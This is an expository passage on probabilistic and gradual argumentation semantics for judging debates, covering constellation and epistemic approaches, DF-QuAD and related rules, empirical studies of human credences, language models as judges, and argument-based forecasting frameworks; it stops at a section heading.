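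An example that Bistarelli and colleagues take from earlier work shows how soon a larger budget lets someone accept contradictory arguments. In an online debate about banning smoking, a troll attacks the proposal with "I like turtles". Nobody answers, so under Dung's theory the troll wins. A budget of 1 restores the proposal, but only because someone had already judged the troll's attack to be very weak and given it a weight of 1. With a budget of 9, one can already accept both that smoking is a matter of free choice and that addiction means it is not. With a budget of 25, one can accept both that governments should ban smoking and that they should not interfere with it.

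Neither debater can be trusted to choose β, since each would pick the value that wins. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) leaves the choice to the user, who sees the possible solutions to an ethical dilemma and the strength of the attacks each one ignores. If the judge fixes β before the debate, the opponent can try to exhaust it with many small attacks, but a judge who fixes it afterwards may be influenced by the answer they prefer.

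A judge can avoid choosing β by finding the smallest budget that would reverse the grounded rule's verdict on a claim. For a rejected claim, this is the smallest budget that admits it, which is 1 for the trial with late scores and 10 for the trial with an unanswered charge of fabrication. For an accepted claim, it is the smallest budget that removes it, such as 94.9 or 15 for the surgery. The judge can then inspect the attacks that would have to be ignored. These budgets don't measure the evidence in a claim's favour, because the graph has no arrows for support. A bare assertion that nobody has attacked is accepted with a budget of 0, as is a claim backed by twenty unchallenged studies.

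## Two meanings of probability in argumentation, and the judge's credences

Under an inconsistency budget, an attack's weight is the amount of the budget used by ignoring it, so the weight cannot represent doubt about whether the attack exists. The constellation approach represents this doubt with probabilities that arguments and attacks belong to the graph. The epistemic approach instead uses probabilities to represent degrees of belief in the arguments. The same graph can give quite different numbers under the two approaches.

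### Adding up the possible graphs

In 2010, Phan Minh Dung and Phan Minh Thang used probabilities of the constellation kind to model disputes before a jury. *Probabilistic Argumentation Frameworks* (Li, Oren and Norman, 2012) gave a general version. Each argument has a probability of being present, and each attack has a probability of being present if both the arguments it connects are present. Calculating the probability that a claim is accepted then takes four steps.

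1. List every graph that can result from keeping or dropping the uncertain arguments and attacks.
2. Compute each graph's probability by multiplying p for everything kept and 1 − p for everything dropped. An attack counts only if both of its arguments are present.
3. Find the grounded extension of each graph.
4. Add up the probabilities of the graphs whose grounded extension contains the claim.

In an example from Li and colleagues, a speaker has two arguments, a and b. The speaker thinks the other participants know an argument c with probability 0.7 and an argument d with probability 0.3. Argument a attacks c, and d attacks a.

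| Present besides a and b | Probability | Is a accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| neither c nor d | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | yes |
| c only | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | yes |
| d only | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | no |
| c and d | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | no |

The probability of accepting a is 0.21 + 0.49 = 0.7, which is the chance that nobody knows d. (The paper's text counts three accepting graphs instead of two, but its total is also 0.7.)

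This number is a forecast of how the exchange will end. It helps a speaker decide whether a is worth raising, which is the use Li and colleagues suggest. It isn't a credence in a, since a speaker can be certain that a is true and still expect d to defeat it.

### Agreement with DF-QuAD on trees, and how it breaks

On a tree that contains only attacks, there is no need to list the graphs. A tree has no undecided arguments, so an argument is accepted exactly when it is present and none of its attackers is accepted. Suppose a is present with probability τ, and its attackers are accepted with probabilities x₁, x₂ and so on. The branches above different attackers have no arguments in common. If all the arguments are independent, the attackers' outcomes are therefore independent too, and

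P(a is accepted) = τ(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…

DF-QuAD gives an argument without supporters this same strength. Both methods give τ at a leaf, so they agree there and at every argument down to the root. If an attack is present with probability w, the factor 1 − x becomes 1 − wx, which matches DF-QuAD with weighted attacks. The reading trial's strength of 0.67 in the previous section is therefore also a constellation probability, when the trial is present with probability 0.7, the objection with probability 0.95 and the attack with probability 0.05.

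The equality fails when two branches share an argument. Suppose argument a states the trial's result, and objections b₁ and b₂ both rely on the same audit. Argument c attacks both objections by replying that the audit concerned a different trial. Arguments a, b₁ and b₂ are certainly in the graph, and c is in it with probability 0.5.

If c is present, it defeats both objections and a is accepted. If c is absent, both objections stand and a is rejected. The constellation approach therefore gives a probability of 0.5 that a is accepted. DF-QuAD gives c a strength of 0.5 and each objection a strength of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the strength of a is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This treats the objections as independent, although both depend on whether c is present. With ten objections from the same audit, the constellation approach still gives 0.5, while DF-QuAD gives about 0.001.

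DF-QuAD can also assign too high a strength. Suppose c attacks both b₁ and another argument, d, which attacks b₂. All the arguments except c are certain to be present. If c is present, it defeats b₁ and d, which leaves b₂ free to defeat a. If c is absent, b₁ defeats a. One of the objections succeeds either way, so the constellation approach assigns 0 to a, but DF-QuAD again assigns it 0.25.

This problem is easy to miss when a debate is recorded as a tree, because c appears once under each objection. If the two copies have independent probabilities, the constellation approach gives 0.25 in the first example as well. To avoid this, somebody has to notice that both copies are the same reply and merge them.

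Even separate arguments may tend to occur together, as when two objections come from the same expert. Li and colleagues call independence a "critical simplifying assumption", and Hunter and Thimm consider it inappropriate in general (*Probabilistic Argumentation with Epistemic Extensions and Incomplete Information*, 2018). One can avoid the assumption by giving a probability to each whole graph, as Anthony Hunter proposed in 2012, but each uncertain argument then doubles the number of probabilities needed.

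### Exact answers and estimates

When all possible graphs are equally likely, the probability that an argument is accepted can be found by counting the graphs in which it is accepted. *Advancing Algorithmic Approaches to Probabilistic Argumentation under the Constellation Approach* (Popescu and Wallner, 2024) shows that this counting is #P-complete even on graphs without cycles, which makes it about as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true. A tree of independent arguments needs only one pass, so the difficulty on graphs without cycles must come from shared arguments.

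Popescu and Wallner use this in an algorithm for a related problem, computing the probability that a given set of arguments is a complete extension, meaning a conflict-free set that contains exactly the arguments it defends. The algorithm sorts the arguments into overlapping groups that form a tree, and works best when the groups are small. Their prototype solved graphs with up to 750 arguments, depending on how the attacks were arranged.

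Sampling is simpler. Li and colleagues draw a random graph by deciding separately for each argument and attack whether to keep it, check whether the claim is accepted, and repeat. The share of accepting graphs estimates the probability. For an error below ε at 95 per cent confidence, the number of samples N must satisfy

N > 4p(1 − p)/ε² − 4

where p is, roughly, the share observed so far. If p is 0.5, an error of one percentage point requires about 10,000 samples, and if p is 0.9, about 3,600. The size of the graph doesn't appear in the formula, though a larger graph makes each sample slower. In their tests, sampling overtook the exact method at about 13 arguments for an error of 0.01 and at about 15 for an error of 0.005.

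A judge rarely needs a probability more precise than that, so the hardness result is not much of an obstacle to using the constellation approach in debates. It is harder to find defensible probabilities for the arguments and for the dependencies between them.

### Belief in an argument

The epistemic approach keeps the graph fixed and models what somebody believes about its arguments. Thimm's *A Probabilistic Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2012) defined a probability distribution over sets of arguments. Hunter and Thimm developed the idea for audiences, such as a person watching a televised debate at home who cannot join in. The credence in an argument a, written P(a), is the total probability of the sets that contain it. For example, given two arguments, a and b, a judge might assign a probability of 0.2 to neither being right, 0.5 to only a, 0.2 to only b and 0.1 to both. Then P(a)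 = 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and P(b) = 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

For Hunter and Thimm, believing an argument means believing both its premises and the step from them to the claim. If the late-scores objection is read as "two schools were late, so the trial is unreliable", a judge who is sure that the schools were late should still give it a low credence, because the step to the claim is weak.

A constellation probability can break rules that seem natural for beliefs. In an example from *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, argument A may attack argument B. The probability is 0.81 that both arguments are present without the attack, 0.09 that both are present with it, 0.01 that only A is present and 0.09 that only B is present. A is therefore accepted with probability 0.91 and B with probability 0.90. These numbers would look contradictory as credences in an attacker and its target, but here they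 only reflect doubt about whether A attacks B.

Epistemic constraints limit which combinations of credences are allowed. The table shows what several of them require when b is the only attacker of a, and which credences they allow for a if b's credence is 0.7.

| Constraint | Requirement | P(a) if P(b) = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferential | if both are above 0.5, a must be above b | at most 0.5, or above 0.7 |
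| Rational | if b is above 0.5, a is at most 0.5 | at most 0.5 |
| Coherent | P(a) + P(b) is at most 1 | at most 0.3 |
| Semi-optimistic | P(a) is at least 1 minus the attackers' total | at least 0.3 |
| Involutary | P(a) + P(b) is exactly 1 | exactly 0.3 |

The founded constraint requires a credence of 1 in any argument without attackers, while the semi-founded constraint requires only 0.5 or more. Hunter and Thimm also allow an audience to disbelieve an unattacked argument, since a viewer may know something about the topic that nobody in the debate has mentioned.

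Thimm's original proposal combined coherence, semi-optimism and the founded constraint. On a graph without cycles, this combination gives every argument a probability of either 0 or 1. The founded constraint gives 1 to unattacked arguments, coherence gives 0 to the arguments they attack, and semi-optimism gives 1 to any argument whose attackers all have 0. These values are Dung's grounded labels written as numbers. The late-scores objection gets 1 and the reading trial gets 0, the verdict that graded methods were meant to avoid. To represent a judge's uncertainty in a debate tree, one has to drop the founded constraint.

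Semi-optimism is the condition that restores belief in a defended argument. Without it, a judge can go on disbelieving a claim after the only objection to it has failed, because coherence only puts a ceiling on credences. For example, suppose a attacks b and b attacks c. Credences of 1 in a, 0 in b and 0 in c satisfy coherence, the founded constraint and a restriction to the values 0, 0.5 and 1, although Dung's theory accepts c. This contradicts Hunter and Thimm's statement that these three conditions are together enough to reproduce Dung's complete labellings, which include the grounded one.

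### How much the constraints leave open

Suppose two objections, b₁ and b₂, attack a claim a, and a judge's credences in them are 0.3 and 0.4. Coherence requires P(a) to be at most 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and semi-optimism requires it to be at least 1 − (0.3 + 0.4) = 0.3. Every value between 0.3 and 0.6 satisfies both constraints, so the judge could either accept or reject the claim at a threshold of 0.5.

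If the claim is right exactly when both objections are wrong, where its probability falls in the range depends on how the objections are related. If b₂ is right whenever b₁ is, the chance that both are wrong is 0.6. If they can never be right together, it is 0.3, and if they are independent, it is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The same is true of the examples with c, where each objection is accepted with probability 0.5 in both graphs, so the probability of a can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. The constellation probabilities are at opposite ends of that range, and DF-QuAD gives the midpoint both times.

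A common way to choose one distribution is to take the one with the greatest entropy,

H = −Σ P(E) log P(E)

where the sum runs over all sets E of arguments. Entropy is highest when the probability is spread evenly, so this rule adds as little information as possible. In the example with two objections it gives P(a) = 0.5, the least committed value in the range. This is above the 0.42 for independent objections because coherence limits the credences in a and b₁ separately, without excluding the possibility that both are right. The maximum-entropy distribution gives that possibility a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

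*Probabilistic Argumentation. An Equational Approach* (2015) solves an equation for each argument instead of starting from constraints. It then treats the solutions as probabilities of independent arguments and multiplies them to get the probability of any combination. This also gives a single answer, but the arguments in a debate may not be independent.

Thimm's main example shows how much the choice of distribution can matter. Five arguments stand for five drugs, and an attack means that one drug interferes with another. Drugs 1 and 2 attack each other, as do drugs 4 and 5. Drugs 2 and 5 attack drug 3, which attacks drug 4. The constraints allow any credence from 0 to 0.5 for drug 3. Maximum entropy gives it 0.5, although two drugs attack it. The average of all permitted distributions gives it 0.14, and the distributions with the least entropy give it 0. A doctor who saw only one of these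 numbers could not tell whether it came from the attacks or from the selection rule.

When a judge has given credences for only some of the arguments, Hunter and Thimm recommend using maximum entropy to fill the gaps, though it is often more honest to report the whole range of values that the given credences allow. Maximum entropy works if the given credences satisfy the constraints. If a judge gives 0.7 to an attacker and 0.6 to its target, no coherent distribution fits, and Hunter and Thimm leave open how to repair the credences.

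When several judges average their credences, the result is coherent if every judge is coherent, but it can violate the weaker rational constraint even if every judge satisfies it. In Hunter and Thimm's example, one judge gives an attacker a credence of 1 and its target 0.4, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.8. Both judges satisfy the constraint, but their averages of 0.7 and 0.6 violate it because the panel then believes both the attacker and its target.

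### Epistemic graphs

The constraints so far treat every attack alike. *Epistemic Graphs for Representing and Reasoning with Positive and Negative Influences* (Hunter, Polberg and Thimm, 2019) lets the modeller write separate constraints for particular arguments. The arrows in an epistemic graph can stand for attack, support or an influence that is neither, and the constraints state how belief in some arguments limits belief in others. Constraints can also link arguments that have no arrow between them.

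Their example is about two passengers who wonder whether their train will be on time. One argument against it is that the service usually runs a little late, another concerns how the train is running now, and a travel app lists the train as on time. Jack travels on this line regularly and distrusts the app. His belief depends mainly on how the train is running, and the app has no effect on it. Jill is new to the line but has found the app reliable elsewhere. As long as she believes the app more than a fellow passenger's complaint about lateness, she believes that the train will be on time. In symbols, Jill's constraint could be

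if P(app) > P(usually late), then P(on time) > 0.5

Jack's graph would have no such constraint. With a standard gradual semantics, one could imitate some of these differences by changing base scores or removing arrows, but the rule for combining arguments would be the same for both passengers.

Epistemic graphs can handle the late-scores objection even if its node contains only the fact that two schools were late. A modeller could require the credence in the trial to stay between 0.65 and 0.7 whenever the credence in the objection is above 0.5. A judge could then give the objection 0.95 and the trial 0.67, a combination that violates coherence.

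This flexibility has a drawback in debates, because somebody has to write the constraints. They refer to particular arguments, so nobody can write them all before the debaters have spoken, and whoever writes them afterwards can decide the result. A claim with ten attackers has 1,024 combinations of believed and disbelieved attackers, and a modeller who wanted full control would have to consider them all. Hunter and colleagues designed epistemic graphs mainly to let one participant in a discussion model another, including people who reason badly or keep relevant facts to themselves. A constraint that describes someone's prejudice is useful for that purpose, but it should not be part of a rule for judging debates.

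### Are the constraints norms for a judge?

Coherence follows from the laws of probability if an attack means that the two arguments cannot both be right, as with two different counts of the primes below some number. Suppose a judge gives such an attacker a probability of 0.7 and its target 0.6. The judge should then be willing to pay 70 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the attacker is right, and 60 cents for the same bet on the target. Together the bets cost $1.30 and pay at most $1, so the judge is certain to lose money.

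However, many objections to evidence don't contradict their targets. An expert can have a conflict of interest and still make a sound argument. If the graph shows the conflict of interest as an attack, a judge who is confident of both violates coherence without making a mistake. A judge's credences should therefore be coherent only if the modeller reserves attacks for real contradictions, or writes each objection as a full argument whose conclusion denies the target.

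Semi-optimism requires the stronger assumption that the graph contains every reason to doubt the claim. Suppose someone guesses that a stock will double within a year, and the only objections are two poor ones, each with a credence of 0.1. The constraint then requires a credence of at least 0.8 in the guess. A gradual semantics with a low base score would avoid this result. The founded constraint is worse still, because it requires certainty in any assertion that nobody has attacked.

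The constraints also don't determine how a judge should update their credences. Suppose a judge gives a claim a credence of 0.8, the opponent raises an objection that contradicts it, and the judge gives the objection 0.6. The credences add up to 1.4, so the judge must change at least one of them to be coherent. But the judge could lower the credence in the claim to 0.4, lower the credence in the objection to 0.2, or reduce both.

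Conditional probability does not settle this under maximum entropy, because supposing that an objection is right leaves the credence in the claim unchanged. *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) proves that if the constraints are linear in the individual credences, as coherence and semi-optimism are, the maximum-entropy distribution makes all the arguments independent. In the example with two objections, supposing that b₁ is right leaves P(a) at 0.5. For b₁ to lower P(a), one has to add the constraint P(b₁) = 1 and compute the distribution again, which gives P(a) = 0. A model in which connected arguments depend on each other could avoid this difference. Potyka's *Abstract Argumentation with Markov Networks* encodes argument graphs as Markov networks, which represent such dependences, and the resulting models satisfy several of Hunter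 and Thimm's constraints.

A judge could also treat the appearance of an argument as evidence and update by Bayes' rule. The size of the update depends on how much likelier the opponent would be to raise the objection if the claim were false than if it were true. Suppose a judge has a credence of 0.8 that the reading trial is sound. The judge expects to hear some complaint as minor as the late scores with probability 0.9 if the trial is sound and 0.95 if it isn't, so hearing one lowers the credence only to 0.79. If the opponent instead produces documents suggesting fabrication, which the judge would expect with probability 0.01 for a sound trial and 0.3 for an unsound one, the credence falls to 0.12. With this method, the judge doesn't have to decide what counts as an attack but does have to estimate how debaters behave.

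### What people did

Sylwia Polberg and Anthony Hunter tested both approaches in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*. They recruited 69 people online and collected 80 responses, 40 for each of two invented dialogues about flu vaccines. Each dialogue grew over five steps. At each step, participants rated their agreement with every statement on a seven-point scale, explained their ratings and judged how the statements were related. Polberg and Hunter converted the ratings to credences from 0 to 1.

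The first dialogue opens with the claim that hospital staff don't need flu shots. The reply is that staff are often exposed to the virus, so shots would help them stay healthy. Polberg and Hunter meant the reply as an attack, but at the first step 18 of the 40 participants saw it as an attack and another 18 saw it as support. In later steps most participants called it an attack, which suggests that some early answers reflected confusion about the task. As the dialogues went on, the share of participants who had marked at least one relation as impossible to classify reached 70 per cent.

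The constellation approach suits these disagreements. If each graph's probability is the share of participants who drew it, the survey gives a distribution over graphs without any assumption of independence. A panel of debate judges could produce such a distribution in the same way.

The ratings fit the epistemic approach, at least in its weaker forms. Most participants used four or more levels of agreement, so three labels would not have been enough. Their ratings usually satisfied the preferential and rational constraints, but satisfied coherence less often. In the first dialogue, they satisfied semi-optimism about twice as often as coherence. Participants rarely gave unattacked statements full belief. Some had good reasons for believing both sides. One agreed both that staff don't need shots, because nobody should force them, and that those who chose to have one would benefit. This person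 saw the two statements as compatible, although the intended graph showed an attack between them.

Few participants changed their minds when they saw new arguments. In the first dialogue, 90 per cent agreed at every step that shots would be good for staff, and 75 per cent disagreed at every step with the statement that staff don't need them. In the second, 17.5 per cent moved between agreement, disagreement and indecision on the statement that the children's vaccine is safe. Some of them moved because of false statements about mercury, and a later correction did not reverse this. It explained that manufacturers had removed a mercury-based preservative years earlier, which some took as an admission that the preservative had been harmful.

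Polberg and Hunter describe the study as exploratory. Many people have firm opinions on vaccines before they read anything, so a judge with no stake in an unfamiliar question might change their credences more. The results are still evidence against using the stronger constraints to predict a human judge's credences. A model that lowers a claim's credence whenever a credible attacker is added would have been wrong about most of these participants.

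### Language models as judges

A language model's credences are easier to test, because we can ask it the same question many times in different forms. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models' probabilities for logically related events often broke the laws of probability, with systematic errors like those people make. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) measured inconsistency by how much a trader could gain from betting against a model's forecasts. Models with more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate.

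Both studies tested models that are now far behind the best ones, and neither asked a model to judge a debate. They give reason to check a model's credences before relying on them, but they don't show how coherent a current model would be as a judge. Their methods would be easy to apply to debate. One could ask a judge for its credence in a claim and, in a separate conversation, for its credence in the claim's negation, then repeat both questions after each new argument.

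A bad judge could pass such a test, because giving every argument a probability of 0.5 satisfies the rational, coherent, semi-optimistic and involutary constraints on any graph. In the second vaccine dialogue, participants could not check the technical claims and often answered that they neither agreed nor disagreed. These answers similarly raised the scores for several constraints, including the rational one. A test of coherence therefore needs to be paired with a test of accuracy on questions with known answers.

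## Whether a strength score can be read as a probability

A judge's credence and an argument's strength both run from 0 to 1, so they are easy to confuse. If a gradual semantics assigns a strength of 0.7 to the claim that the reading programme works, a judge might take this as a 70 per cent chance that it works. Whether that is correct depends on what the score is meant to measure and how the formula treats evidence.

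### Three readings of 0.7

If strength is a probability of truth, about seven in ten claims with a score of 0.7 should be true. *Towards a Model of Argument Strength for Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* attributes a probabilistic approach to Nielsen and Parsons, and partly to Yanal, who start from the probabilities that an argument's premises are true. *Forecasting with jury-based probabilistic argumentation* (Toni, Rago and Cyras) combines people's subjective probability estimates into predictions. *Retrieval and Argumentation Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2025) uses QBAFs to assess how plausible a future event is, which comes close to reading strength as a probability.

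Others read strength as a degree of acceptability. Alfano and colleagues use a scale from 0 (total rejection) to 1 (total acceptance). The same survey of approaches that mentions Nielsen and Parsons puts Selinger in this group. On this reading, a claim can score 0.7 because it has stood up fairly well to the objections raised so far, but we cannot infer from that score how often such claims are true.

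The weakest reading treats the score as a rank. Amgoud and Ben-Naim's ranking-based semantics, for example, only put arguments in order. Squaring every score preserves that order, but it turns 0.7 into 0.49, which fails a threshold of 0.5. A judge who accepts claims above a fixed threshold therefore needs more than a rank.

In *Philosophical reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability*, Prakken argues that anyone who proposes a gradual semantics should state which aspect of argument strength it models. He classifies these aspects following Aristotle's distinction between logic, dialectic and rhetoric. An argument can persuade an audience and still fail under criticism, so there is no reason to expect one number to measure both persuasiveness and resistance to criticism.

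### A claim and its negation

The probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1. Their strengths also sum to 1 under a rule that satisfies Potyka's duality principle, provided the negation's graph swaps attacks with supports and gives the negation a base score of 1 − τ, where τ is the claim's base score. The table shows this test on the earlier graph, where the claim has a base score of 0.5, one attacker of 0.9 and five supporters of 0.3 each.

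| Semantics | Claim | Negation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.63 | 0.37 | 1 |
| MLP-based | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Euler-based | 0.61 | 0.41 | 1.02 |

The Euler-based sum can be above or below 1. *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation* (Potyka, 2018) gives examples where the sum is 1.04 for a base score of 0.7 and 0.99 for a base score of 0.2. For a base score of 0.5, the sum approaches 1.25 as support grows.

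Passing the test is weak evidence that a rule's strength scores can be read as probabilities. Three rules pass, but they give the same claim three different strengths, and at most one of these can be its probability.

The test also covers only questions with two answers. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and each candidate has a base score of 1/3 and one supporting argument of strength 0.6. The evidence is equally strong for all three, so the probabilities should stay at 1/3. DF-QuAD raises each candidate to 0.73, for a total of 2.2, and the MLP-based rule raises each to 0.48, for a total of 1.43. If each supporting argument also attacks the other two candidates, the MLP-based strengths fall to 0.22 each and the total to 0.65. Dividing each strength by the total would restore 1/3, but neither rule includes that step.

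### Independent evidence

If several pieces of evidence are independent of one another, both when the claim is true and when it is false, Bayes' rule gives

ln(new odds) = ln(old odds) + ln L₁ + ln L₂ + …

where each L is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times likelier that piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The MLP-based rule has the same form:

ln(odds of σ) = ln(odds of τ) + (y₁ + y₂ + …) − (x₁ + x₂ + …)

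The base score corresponds to the prior probability in Bayes' rule, and each supporter's strength corresponds to the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio. No strength exceeds 1, so one supporter can multiply the odds by at most e, or about 2.7. A DNA match that is a million times more likely if the suspect is guilty than if the suspect is innocent would have to count as about 14 supporters of full strength.

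A supporting argument's strength also doesn't measure how much the argument should raise the probability of the claim. Suppose everyone agrees that a burglar drove a red car and was right-handed, and that the suspect fits both descriptions. If 10 per cent of other people drive red cars and 90 per cent are right-handed, the car multiplies the odds of guilt by 10 and the handedness by only 1.1. Because neither fact is in doubt, both supporters have strength 1, and the MLP-based rule multiplies the odds by 2.7 for each.

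Potyka's version with weights on the arrows can fix this when the supporters have strength 1. Weights of ln 10 (about 2.30) for the car and 0.11 for the handedness then give the same answer as Bayes' rule. Suppose instead that a judge sees a 50% chance that the suspect drives a red car, both before and after the debate. The judge has learned nothing about the car, but a supporter of strength 0.5 with a weight of 2.30 still multiplies the odds of guilt by 3.2.

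Alfano and colleagues complain that no attack can lower a base score of 1 under the MLP-based rule. Bayes' rule can't lower a probability of 1 either, so if scores are read as probabilities, the mistake is assigning a base score of 1.

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the same factor for each of ten equally informative pieces of evidence. Under the quadratic energy rule, the factor varies. Starting from a base score of 0.5, the first supporter of strength 0.1 multiplies the odds by 1.02 and the tenth by 1.15.

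DF-QuAD has a probabilistic meaning in special cases. The previous section gave one for trees of attacks. If a claim has only supporters,

1 − σ = (1 − τ)(1 − y₁)(1 − y₂)…

If a claim is true exactly when at least one of several independent reasons holds, this is the probability that the claim is false. Strength can't be read as a probability in this way when the claim has both attackers and supporters. Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.5, an attacker with strength 0.9 that would disprove it, and a supporter with strength 0.5 that would prove it. The attacker and supporter can't both be right. Excluding the case where they are and rescaling the other probabilities gives the claim a probability of 0.14, while DF-QuAD gives it a strength of 0.30.

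### Where base scores come from

Even a formula that matched Bayes' rule would need a base score that is a probability. In a 2018 report, Potyka suggests setting base scores from the reputation of an argument's source, the source's past success rate, or the number of likes or retweets. A success rate is a frequency, which makes it closer to a probability than a retweet count, which measures popularity. Potyka later noted that on graphs without cycles one can learn the base scores and weights from data, using the standard training method for neural networks. Training on claims whose truth is known is the most promising way to get strengths that can be read as probabilities, because it can penalise strengths that don't match the outcomes.

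In newer systems, language models often supply the numbers. Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting*, had a model write arguments for and against a prediction and then score each one. The prediction itself started at 0.5, but they explain that the starting score could instead reflect what is known about the claim. The claim that a tennis player will win the next professional match might start at 0.5 if nothing is known about the player, at 0.03 for an amateur, and at 0.7 for the season's top-ranked player.

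Such a base score makes it easy to count evidence twice. If the claim starts at 0.7 because the player is ranked first, and a debater then adds the ranking as a supporter of strength 0.9, the MLP-based rule raises the claim to 0.85 and DF-QuAD raises it to 0.97, although the ranking adds no new information. To avoid this, one can leave the supporter out or remove its effect from the base score. Under the MLP-based rule, lowering the base score to 0.49 gives the claim a strength of 0.70 once the supporter is added.

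People may not be able to make this separation themselves. Oren and Yun (2025), in *Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation*, argue that people often confuse an argument's base score with its final strength and struggle to give exact figures for either. Their method therefore asks for a range of final strengths for each argument and works backwards to the base scores. It applies only to graphs that contain only attacks. Suppose argument *a* attacks argument *b*, and a judge puts *a*'s strength between 0.8 and 1. Under the h-categorizer, *b*'s strength can then be at most 1 / 1.8, or about 0.56, even if its base score is 1. If the judge puts *b*'s strength between 0.6 and 0.7, no base scores fit, and the method helps the judge revise the ranges. If the judge settles on 0.8 for *a* and 0.4 for *b*, *b*'s base score must be 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72.

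Checking a judge's numbers against the graph can show that they don't fit it, but not that they are right. Base scores chosen to reproduce a judge's verdict can't be evidence for that verdict. They become useful when somebody adds another argument, because the semantics can then be used to predict how much the verdict should change.

### Claims that state a chance

In debates about uncertain events, debaters often claim a specific probability, for example that the chance of some event is 70 per cent. The strength of this claim is a separate number from the 70 per cent. A judge may think the figure is about right but give little credence to its being exactly right. Similarly, denying that the chance is 70 per cent doesn't mean asserting that it is 30 per cent.

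Anyone attacking such a claim has to say whether the figure is too high or too low. Suppose one objection supports 90 per cent and another supports 50 per cent equally well. In an ordinary QBAF both are attackers, so together they weaken the claim more than either would alone. But since the objections are equally strong and in opposite directions, 70 per cent still looks about right.

Irwin, Rago and Toni designed *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* in 2022 to deal with this problem. They point out that the constellation and epistemic approaches use probabilities to express uncertainty about arguments, but don't let people argue about a probability. Their example is whether organisers would cancel or postpone the Tokyo 2020 Olympics.

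1. The group agrees on a starting forecast, such as 15 per cent.
2. Someone proposes a new forecast of 75 per cent, citing a poll in which 80 per cent of the Japanese public wanted the games cancelled.
3. Participants add amendment arguments. An increase argument says that the proposed figure is too low, and a decrease argument says that it is too high. Ordinary pro and con arguments then support or attack the amendments.
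4. Each participant votes on the pro and con arguments, on a scale from 0 to 1, and these votes become their base scores. Nobody votes on the amendments, which all start at 0.5. DF-QuAD computes the amendments' strengths separately for each participant.
5. The participant's confidence score C is the average strength of the increase arguments minus the average strength of the decrease arguments, with 0 for a side that has none.
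6. The participant makes a forecast F. If the proposed forecast is P, F must be above P when C is positive and below P when C is negative, and |F − P| / P must not exceed |C|.

If Alice's confidence score is −0.5, she can lower the 75 per cent by up to half, to 37.5 per cent. The system blocks any forecast outside that range until she changes it, revises her votes or adds an argument. Once everyone has an allowed forecast, the system takes a weighted average as the group's new forecast. The strengths limit how far a probability can move, but they are not probabilities themselves.

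The limit depends on how the question is worded. If the proposal gives an event a 10 per cent chance of happening and a participant's confidence score is 0.5, the participant can give a probability of up to 15 per cent. If the group instead debates whether the event will fail to happen, the proposal is 90 per cent, the score is −0.5, and the participant can give a probability as low as 45 per cent, which implies a 55 per cent chance that the event happens. A limit on the change in log-odds would be the same for both wordings.

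The confidence score has problems too. An increase argument that nobody has discussed keeps its strength of 0.5, so merely asserting that the figure is too low allows a forecast 1.5 times as high. The score also averages the arguments' strengths, so adding an increase argument of 0.2 to one of 0.8 lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.5. This reduces how far a participant can raise the forecast, even though the added argument is a reason to raise it.

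### Forecasts that fit the arguments

*ArguCast*, a 2023 workshop paper by Gorur, Rago and Toni, avoids the problem of direction by having participants debate the event instead of the figure. The root of the graph is the claim that the event will happen, and each participant's forecast is a degree of belief in that claim. The paper calls a forecast rational if it is on the same side of 0.5 as the claim's strength. This is too strict for unlikely events. Someone may accept good arguments for a tennis player winning a tournament and still put the chance at only 30 per cent because there are many strong competitors.

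Their 2025 paper on coherence therefore uses two thresholds, one for the strength and one for the forecast. The forecast's threshold can be the event's expected probability, such as 0.2 for winning the tournament. If the strength is above its own threshold of 0.5, the forecast must be above 0.2. A strength of 0.6 is now coherent with a forecast of 30 per cent, because the rule considers only whether each value is above or below its threshold.

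A strength score can even point in the wrong direction, because every argument that a forecaster agrees with gets a base score of 0.5, however important it is. Suppose a forecaster agrees that a player has a new racket, served well last week and has just broken a wrist. The first two arguments support a win and the third attacks it. DF-QuAD gives the win a strength of 0.63, so with both thresholds at 0.5, a coherent forecaster must put the chance of winning above 50 per cent despite the broken wrist.

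If the forecaster disagrees with an argument, the method replaces it with its negation and turns an attack into a support. Denying that the player has a broken wrist therefore raises the score for a win from 0.5 to 0.75 if there are no other arguments. Under Bayes' rule, a broken wrist would be strong evidence against a win, but learning that the player's wrist isn't broken would hardly change the odds, because few players have a broken wrist.

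Gorur and colleagues also tested whether people agree with the coherence rule. They recruited 100 people online and showed them short debates with the votes and forecast of a fictitious forecaster called Alex. The 46 who passed every attention check gave 184 answers about whether they agreed with Alex's forecast. Their answers matched the rule in 96 cases, and they accepted 76 of the 128 forecasts that broke it. Gorur and colleagues conclude that forecasting systems need to enforce coherence, because people don't follow the rule naturally and the team's other experiments linked coherence to better accuracy. But some participants may have rejected the assumption that all of Alex's arguments mattered equally, or had their own view of the forecast.

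### Rewarding a good forecast

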